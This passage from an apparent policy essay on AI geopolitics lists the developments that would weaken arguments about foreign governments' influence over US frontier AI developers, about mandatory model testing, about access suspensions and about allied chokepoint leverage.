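Leicht's claim about influence would look wrong if a frontier developer delayed or altered a model to satisfy a foreign government even though Washington told it not to. This would most likely happen in the EU, if the Commission ordered a developer to fix something and the company complied without getting the order withdrawn. A fix that a developer makes willingly after a British test is weaker evidence against him, because his argument is mainly about pressure.

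The case for influence would be weaker if the September episode happened again and nothing followed, for example if the next powerful model went on sale worldwide with no test outside the US and every government that had called for mandatory testing bought it anyway. The public repository of evaluation results promised in November's joint declaration offers an earlier check. If it is still empty at the end of 2027, the signatories were not prepared to do more than sign.

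A long suspension of access for a country that had built its public services around an American model would damage the case for the adoption strategy. The June suspension ended before anyone had to find a replacement. Caffarra would have to reconsider if European companies that worked closely with American developers kept their access through the next ban while those that stayed away did not.

The case for using chokepoints as leverage faces the most direct test, because the US could cut off its allies again at any time. If it does, they can withhold a shipment or keep supplying. In June, no ally appears to have withheld anything.
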